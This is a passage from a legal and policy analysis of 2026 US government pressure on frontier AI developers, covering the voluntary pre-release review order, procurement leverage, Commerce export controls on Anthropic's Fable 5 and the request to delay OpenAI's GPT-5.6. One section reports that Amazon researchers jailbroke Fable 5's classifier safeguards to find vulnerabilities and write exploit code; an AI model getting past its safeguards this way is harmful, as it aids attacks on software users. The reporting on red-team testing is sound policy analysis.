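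Older rulings on software offer support to both developers and the government. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to export rules on encryption software, an appeals court held that source code is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A developer that publishes a model's weights could rely on *Junger*, although hardly anyone reads weights to learn an idea. A developer that only sells access to a model publishes no code, and would have to argue that the model's answers are the developer's own speech. The free speech claim looks weak if officials want a delay because the model can break into computer networks, since their concern, as in *Corley*, is what the software does. A developer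 has a much stronger claim if officials punish it for complaining publicly about the request.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, whether or not they affect speech. The decision generally must be "final", meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Lin held that Hegseth's boycott order was final, even though it was a post on X, because the head of the department had issued it, it took effect at once, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to renew contracts. She thought it a "close call" whether his instruction to designate Anthropic was final by itself. She ruled for several agencies on this type of claim because they had taken only interim steps.

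A request to wait 30 days is further from that standard, since it leaves the decision with the company. Lin cited an earlier case in which an appeals court found legal consequences partly because nobody had suggested that compliance was "somehow optional". An official who writes "this is voluntary" therefore makes the request much harder to challenge in court, even if the developer doesn't believe the request is optional. Requests from the White House can be harder still to challenge, because courts do not treat the president as an agency under the Act. Whether the Act covers a particular White House office depends on how much independent authority that office has.

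The last uncertainty is whether a company that complied would sue. The businesses under pressure did not bring any of the three Supreme Court cases. Publishers sued over the Rhode Island lists, the NRA over the pressure on insurers, and states and users over the pressure on platforms. Anthropic sued only after it had refused and the government had acted against it. A developer that has agreed to a delay still wants officials' goodwill for its next model, and outsiders who sued in its place would have trouble showing standing under *Murthy*.

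Officials also benefit from the time a court case takes. Lin granted her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, and then suspended it for a week so that the government could appeal. At that speed, if a developer sued on the first day of a 30-day delay, its order would take effect on day 24.

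## April to June 2026: the executive order on voluntary review and the power of federal purchasing

On April 7, 2026, four weeks after suing the government, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

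Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and patch flaws in their software before anyone hostile had a comparable model.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Trump administration had resisted most AI regulation since taking office in 2025, but officials now faced a specific danger, and the timing of a private company's release had become a national security question.

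The White House soon began to influence who could use Anthropic's Mythos model. It told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He noted that officials had scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5 less closely, although tests suggested that model was almost as capable.

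Mythos probably sped up a change that had already begun. The White House cyber office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that work on the plan predated Mythos.

### The 90-day draft and the cancelled signing

In early May the White House was considering several options, including a formal government review of new models before release. Some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block a release. Company sources told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures and partly to get defensive tools to the people who needed them (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

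Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went furthest in public, saying on May 6 that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

The draft order that followed was much milder. Gizmodo published the text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Technology companies had pushed for 14 days, according to press reports cited in Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still indicated that they favoured the order.

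Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

According to most accounts, David Sacks called President Trump and argued against signing the order. He had attended briefings on it that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier models, also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk said that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

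Besides the fear of licensing, Sacks had argued on his podcast that government approval before release would solve a problem that "didn't really exist", since Anthropic and its rivals were already keeping such models from the public. Anthropic did withhold Mythos, but his argument depends on every later developer making the same choice, including those that are behind and eager to launch.

Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him that week to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

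### What changed in 12 days

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes to the order. The 90-day window had become 30 days, and agencies now had to consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

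Sacks disagreed. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes him calling the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Avoiding delays is plausible if a company gives the government access while still running its own safety tests.

If the review window delays a launch, cutting it from 90 days to 30 may have made the request harder to refuse, because a long delay was the best reason to stay out. The hypothetical developer that loses $100 million by waiting 30 days would lose about $300 million by waiting 90, if losses rise in proportion. With a 20% chance of a $1 billion federal purchase at stake, it expects to lose $200 million by refusing. It would refuse the 90-day request but accept the 30-day one.

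### Section 3, step by step

The review process is in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, and fix the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They need no developer's consent.
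2. The NSA director makes the designation after consulting White House officials and CISA. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, but the order does not require the director to wait for such a request.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. This step needs the developer's consent, and the framework must protect its secrets and intellectual property.
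4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that can use the model before its general release. This also needs the developer's cooperation, but the order doesn't say who decides if the two sides disagree.

The wording of the designation step is ambiguous. The order tells agencies to determine a threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, a phrase that could refer to the threshold alone. Tillipman reads it as also covering the decision on each model, which seems the natural reading, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

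Officials can legally designate a model against its developer's wishes, but in practice they still need access to it. They can pay to use a model that is already on the market, whereas an unreleased one is on the developer's own servers. The developer's consent therefore matters most for the models that the order was meant to catch early.

If testers find something alarming, the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days or stop a launch, and it doesn't require the developer to fix anything. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that officials also have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving their views on trusted partners. If the hypothetical developer waited three weeks for a designation, gave the government its 30 days, and then spent two weeks agreeing on a list of partners, it would have waited 65 days, of which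 the order limits only 30.

The 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The order does not define "trusted partner", so it is unclear whether a participating developer could show the model to UK AISI or a private tester during that time. A technology industry source speaking to Axios about the May draft had similarly asked whether companies could still share models with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

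### A secret threshold set by an intelligence agency

Although CAISI already tested the main developers' models, the order gave the decisive judgment to the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, and made CAISI's parent body one of several offices to consult. This had a practical reason, since CAISI's experts, as Kahn noted, do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced cyber skills found in parts of the national security establishment.

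People who disagreed about the rest of the order criticized its secrecy. Dean Ball objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. His colleague Samuel Hammond was glad the order existed and worried less about licensing. But he thought having a spy agency review models before release could reduce trust in them abroad, and he proposed leaving the main work with CAISI.

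Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that the test questions must stay secret but objects to hiding the standard as well. She would have CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and keep the NSA's knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. Developers would then know roughly what officials were looking for without seeing the questions. But a week after the signing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report she cites, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

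### What the disclaimer leaves out

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The May draft had the same sentence.

The administration and its allies described this clause as stronger than it is. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), omits the words "in this section", and Sacks said that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause only prevents officials from using Section 3 as their authority for a licence, and Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

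A developer would also struggle to enforce the disclaimer. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The disclaimer might still help a company if an agency cited Section 3 as its legal basis for demanding approval, because a judge could point to the order's words. It would do little for a company that agreed to wait because it feared losing government business.

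### How purchasing could make review compulsory

Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic welcomed the order. Tillipman thinks the companies had ordinary reasons to do this, since they would help write the framework and could use their cooperation to argue against a mandatory system. But they also sell to the federal government and want to sell more. In her view, even if the disclaimer is sincere, the government can get the same result by making participation a condition of its contracts. She describes three ways this could happen.

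Congress could pass a statute about what agencies may buy. Her model is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. The law did not regulate the commercial market, but vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep a separate version for the government. Other large buyers then began asking for the same proof of accessibility.

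The executive branch could also write participation into its own purchasing rules. The president issues an order, the White House budget office turns it into guidance, and agencies put the guidance into contracts. This had already happened with a 2025 order against "woke AI". The Energy Department made compliance with the resulting principles "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warned that it could terminate contracts for noncompliance. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order went further, telling defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

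The least visible way to make the voluntary review binding in practice requires no general rule. A contracting officer can ask bidders whether they take part in the review and favour those that do, or can consider participation when judging whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), published in March 2026, had already called regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate".

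### Pass or fail, or a better score

An agency can use participation in the review as what Tillipman calls a floor or a discriminator. A floor is a pass/fail condition, so a developer that stays out of the review cannot win the contract. A discriminator is a scoring advantage. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for taking part. One developer takes part and earns 82 of the other 90 points, for a total of 92. A rival with a better product earns 88 but stays out, so it loses even though no rule required it to take part.

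Tillipman thinks the scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. Once most bidders take part, an agency can turn the advantage into a minimum requirement without excluding many of them.

Agencies have a good reason to rely on the central review, because few of them can test a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves and no official wants to have chosen a model that led to a major breach. CAISI had agreed in March to support the evaluation of models on USAi, the platform agencies use to try out and adopt AI. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Cooperating with the review may therefore help a developer reach those customers.

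### Passing the duties to subcontractors

A developer can face this pressure without signing a federal contract. Many agencies buy AI inside another product, such as a contractor's software that sends questions to a developer's model. If the agency's contract includes a duty that covers the model, the contractor has to get the developer to meet that duty.

Some clauses also bind subcontractors, and the Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI applies to them at every level. Even without such a clause, the main contractor must certify that it is meeting its contract, and it could be liable under the False Claims Act if a failure by the AI developer supplying it makes an important certification false. That gives the contractor a strong reason to write the same duties into its agreement with the developer. The rules do not cover purely commercial sales, although a developer may follow them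 for all customers to avoid running two versions of its service.

These indirect sales can determine whether a developer accepts a delay. If the hypothetical developer made $40 million in profit from its own federal contracts, it would not accept a delay costing $100 million to keep them. But if contractors that build on its model brought in another $150 million and would leave if it refused, accepting the delay would cost less than refusing.

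### Whether FedRAMP and CMMC are good precedents

Tillipman supports her prediction with two earlier programmes. One is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets a common security standard for cloud services so that agencies don't each repeat the analysis. It began as White House budget office guidance on how agencies should authorise these services. In practice, companies soon needed FedRAMP approval to sell cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote the programme into law.

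The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers defence contractors, grew out of a 2010 executive order on how the government handles sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon now enforces it through a contract clause that requires companies that handle such information, or other non-public contract data, to reach a specified level of security.

Both cases show that a federal policy can become a condition of doing business without starting as one. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Tillipman picked two programmes that became binding, and a fair estimate would also count the federal frameworks that stayed optional. Industry opposition also narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

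The June order also differs from FedRAMP and CMMC in purpose. Those programs check whether a supplier can protect the government's information, an obvious concern for a buyer. Designation as a covered model under the order reflects how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, and Tillipman stresses that it is a risk label, not a seal of approval. An agency that wants help drafting letters has no reason to insist on a covered model, and many suitable models would fall below the threshold. The agency could ask whether the developer had submitted its models for review, but this would be less relevant to its own needs than information security is.

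Unlike FedRAMP's standard, which companies can read before they apply, the NSA's threshold is secret. The new system is therefore harder to turn into an ordinary contract term, since a bidder cannot promise to meet a standard it hasn't seen. If agencies use the system anyway, the secrecy also makes it worse for companies, because a losing bidder can challenge a contract's published scoring but may not be able to challenge the classified benchmark behind it.

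Frontier developers may also have more bargaining power than most federal suppliers because there are so few of them. An agency that insisted on participation might have to do without the best model, and even the NSA reportedly used Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Suppliers can win concessions when the rules are public. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, asked for comments on a new contract clause for large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the proposal was softer than an earlier draft. It protected trade secrets and required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating its contract for cause. A company has no public rule to comment on if a contracting officer quietly prefers bidders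 that take part in the review.

Tillipman's argument is therefore strongest for companies that depend on federal work and for agencies buying cyber tools, since a model's ability to attack networks is plainly relevant to those purchases. It is weaker as a prediction that federal purchasing will bind every frontier developer, because the government would need other leverage over a company that earns most of its money from private customers.

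### Hardening or improvising

The main objection to the order was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntarism a "fiction" in comments reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray warned more cautiously in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review window and the trusted partner system "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

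Frazier and Rozenshtein had made nearly the opposite argument when Trump cancelled the signing. They accepted that a voluntary programme could become the model for a compulsory one, but they argued that the government was already obtaining access to models case by case and would continue without the order. They expected that after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise something much harsher than the draft.

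Others thought the order would change little. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as largely an extension of the testing developers had already agreed to, and Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

By the end of June, Ball believed events had proved the first objection right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he cited the government's action against Anthropic and its request to OpenAI as evidence that the order had created a de facto licensing regime. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify.

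His description of the result is persuasive, but it is doubtful that the order caused it. The framework was not due until August 1, so officials could not have been applying it in June. They used an export control letter and an informal request, both of which they could have sent without the order. The White House had also objected to wider access to Mythos before Trump signed the order. These events fit Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvisation at least as well as they fit the fear that voluntary review would become binding.

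However, the order did little to prevent improvisation. Chilson thought it might improve on an informal approach that was already open to arbitrary use, but that its lack of deadlines could let officials pick winners and losers. A published threshold and a time limit for each decision would have met much of both objections, because developers would have known when the review was over and officials would have had less room to invent new conditions.

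## June and July 2026: government limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. Both were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to stop users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biological subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

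Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreigners without a licence. Before the end of the month, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Although OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order, the public waited roughly two to three weeks for each company's best model.

### A disputed flaw in Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling harmful cyber work. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach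 anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

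The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in later tests, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

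The company ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but they measure the right thing, which is how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work the attacker must still do, and how easily someone could find the technique. No such scale existed in June. A source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that one might have made the export controls unnecessary.

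They also disagree about what happened before the order. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic doesn't mention such a request in either of its two statements. If Sacks is right, Commerce issued its order because Anthropic had turned down an informal request. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to pause or repair the model voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

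### From the June 12 letter to the worldwide shutdown

Anthropic received the Commerce letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

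Export rules treat anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, whose access the letter did not restrict.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides then talked daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic still could not offer Fable 5.

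The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. That makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could name every organisation with access to Mythos 5 but not everyone with access to a public product.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, the company had agreed to three things:

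- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its word.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view comes only from Anthropic's summary, but if CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the flaw justified a worldwide order.

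Anthropic also announced its own commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the industry. It said that these partly reflected what it was already doing.

Even so, Lutnick's June 30 letter changed Anthropic's position. The published terms of CAISI's testing agreements mention no penalty for a developer that stops cooperating, but the letter made cooperation on future models one of the conditions for lifting the controls. If Anthropic now withdrew from testing, it would risk another order. OpenAI and Google faced no such written condition.

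### How an is-informed letter works

In an is-informed letter, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. BIS normally sends the letter privately. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a general rule would need. The company can then apply for a licence or stop the transactions. Continuing without a licence is illegal.

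BIS has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore finds nothing new in the method. It calls the order's breadth unprecedented, because the order barred every foreign national worldwide from using a product that previously had no export restrictions.

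Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence agency, or serve military intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

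Neither ground easily fits the letter. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered foreign persons of any nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

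The four House members pointed out that section 4817 has its own process for identifying an emerging technology, with interagency review and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had followed it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. This explains BIS's general practice but leaves open whether Commerce may rely on the emerging technology statute while skipping the process in that statute.

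Kessler also told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's assessment of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The legal dispute is over what crosses the border when a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. The model stays on a server, and the user receives only an answer. Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and treats the release as an export to that person's country. The rules for ordinary and deemed exports both assume that the foreign person obtains the technology.

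Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote about the order on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He thought the legal authority for the order was plausible, and that the strength of the government's case depended on exactly what the government was controlling.

The model's weights were the best fit because they are clearly technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. The model's answers were a second possibility. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using certain items, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might meet that definition. A control on all use of the model was the hardest to defend, because foreigners have traditionally needed no licence to use American software online. In January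 the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce the power to control such use.

The published letter was of the third kind, since it named the two models and never mentioned particular answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that treating access as an export is a considerable stretch. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release of the technology in it, and that potential access to technology isn't a release either.

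The essay also addresses the reply it expects from Commerce, which concerns distillation. A foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, so access gradually gives away some of the technology. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Skilled people can work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export. It is therefore hard to say why the possibility of distillation should make giving a foreigner access to a model a deemed export.

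That comparison is useful only for foreigners within the United States. For users abroad, the better evidence is three BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown describes as widely relied on. In them, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. BIS still had all three on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

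Commerce's claim to control all access therefore looks weak. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had listed the dangerous kinds of answer and required Anthropic to keep those from foreigners. That would have raised the technical dispute about how well the safeguards worked, which the letter did not address.

### What a court could have done

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that law's provisions on judicial review. This rules out one of the legal grounds Anthropic used in California to challenge the Pentagon's boycott. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution.

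Legion Legaltech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, was the first to challenge the order in court. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model and its outputs are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Courts are generally reluctant to block an order that is no longer in force, but Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back, which gave the company some basis for arguing that the dispute was not over.

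A court challenge would again have been slow. Even if a court had ruled on the export order as quickly as one did on Anthropic's March injunction, the ruling would have come at about the time Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic objected publicly, complied, and negotiated.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 24 Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model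 before launch.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". There were 20 of them, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. The partners used the model through Amazon's cloud service, and OpenAI planned to add more partners the following week.

It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. Altman's memo to staff described approval "customer by customer", but OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds more like notification. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI said it sent names and the government gave feedback. They also describe the first users as customers the government had approved. There are no reports of OpenAI going ahead with a customer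 that officials opposed.

In OpenAI's published tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not put together a complete working attack on its own, which kept it below OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

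Altman was blunter on social media, where he announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post. It is good evidence that the request changed the company's plans, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI complied out of fear, caution or a wish to be helpful.

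CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on July 9. The release went ahead that day, 13 days after the preview began.

### A green light that nobody gave

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for the launch. OpenAI also said that government leaders had given it a green light, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026). But a White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

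This is legally correct. The June order created no licence, and OpenAI could have released the model on June 26 without breaking any rule the White House had cited. But it is a less convincing description of what happened. Officials asked the company to wait and commented on its customers, and at some point the company understood that it could go ahead. Lutnick also reportedly wanted the model "tested and approved", which is hard to reconcile with a process that involves no approval.

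The denial also had a practical effect, because if the White House made no decision, OpenAI had nothing to appeal and a customer shut out of the preview had no official to ask for reasons.

Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not say what they were. The changes may have made the model considerably safer, which would easily justify a 13-day delay, or they may have been adjustments to the launch plan that did little for security. Outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile without at least a general description of the changes.

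### Pressure on the last holdout

Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to let the government test its models. According to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), the New York Times reported in late June that the administration had been pressing the company by email to submit its most capable models. Meta spokesman Francis Brennan said the company shared the government's goals and expected to sign an agreement soon. Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails said, and the report does not mention a threat.

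In April Meta released Muse Spark but did not make it available to download, which gave the government a new reason to ask for the company's help with testing. Anyone could download Meta's earlier Llama models, so officials could test them after release without that help.

Refusing was probably riskier for the last developer that had not yet agreed. Officials would have found it awkward to act against five developers at once but could focus on a single holdout, whose competitors had all accepted the burden of testing. This is an inference from Meta's position. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta attended the White House briefing on the new testing framework on August 4, but attendance doesn't show that a company has signed anything.

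### The order and the request compared

| | Commerce order to Anthropic | White House request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Legal authority cited | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations | None reported |
| Stated penalty | Civil and criminal penalties | None reported |
| Immediate effect | No access for anyone | Access for about 20 organisations |
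| Length | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | 13 days from preview to general release |
| End | A letter with conditions and a right to restore the controls | A reported green light that the White House denied giving |
| Route to court | A customer sued on June 23 | No formal decision to challenge |

Once Anthropic had the letter, it had little to weigh under the cost-of-refusal test. If it had defied Commerce, it would have publicly breached a legal order while already in court with the Pentagon, so p, the chance of government action, was close to 100%.

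OpenAI had a real choice about whether to comply. Neither company has published its losses from the limits, but the number of days without a general release gives a rough measure. OpenAI lost 13 days by complying, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18. If OpenAI had expected the same treatment as Anthropic and had counted every day as equally harmful, complying would have made sense only if it thought the chance of an order was above 72% (13 ÷ 18).

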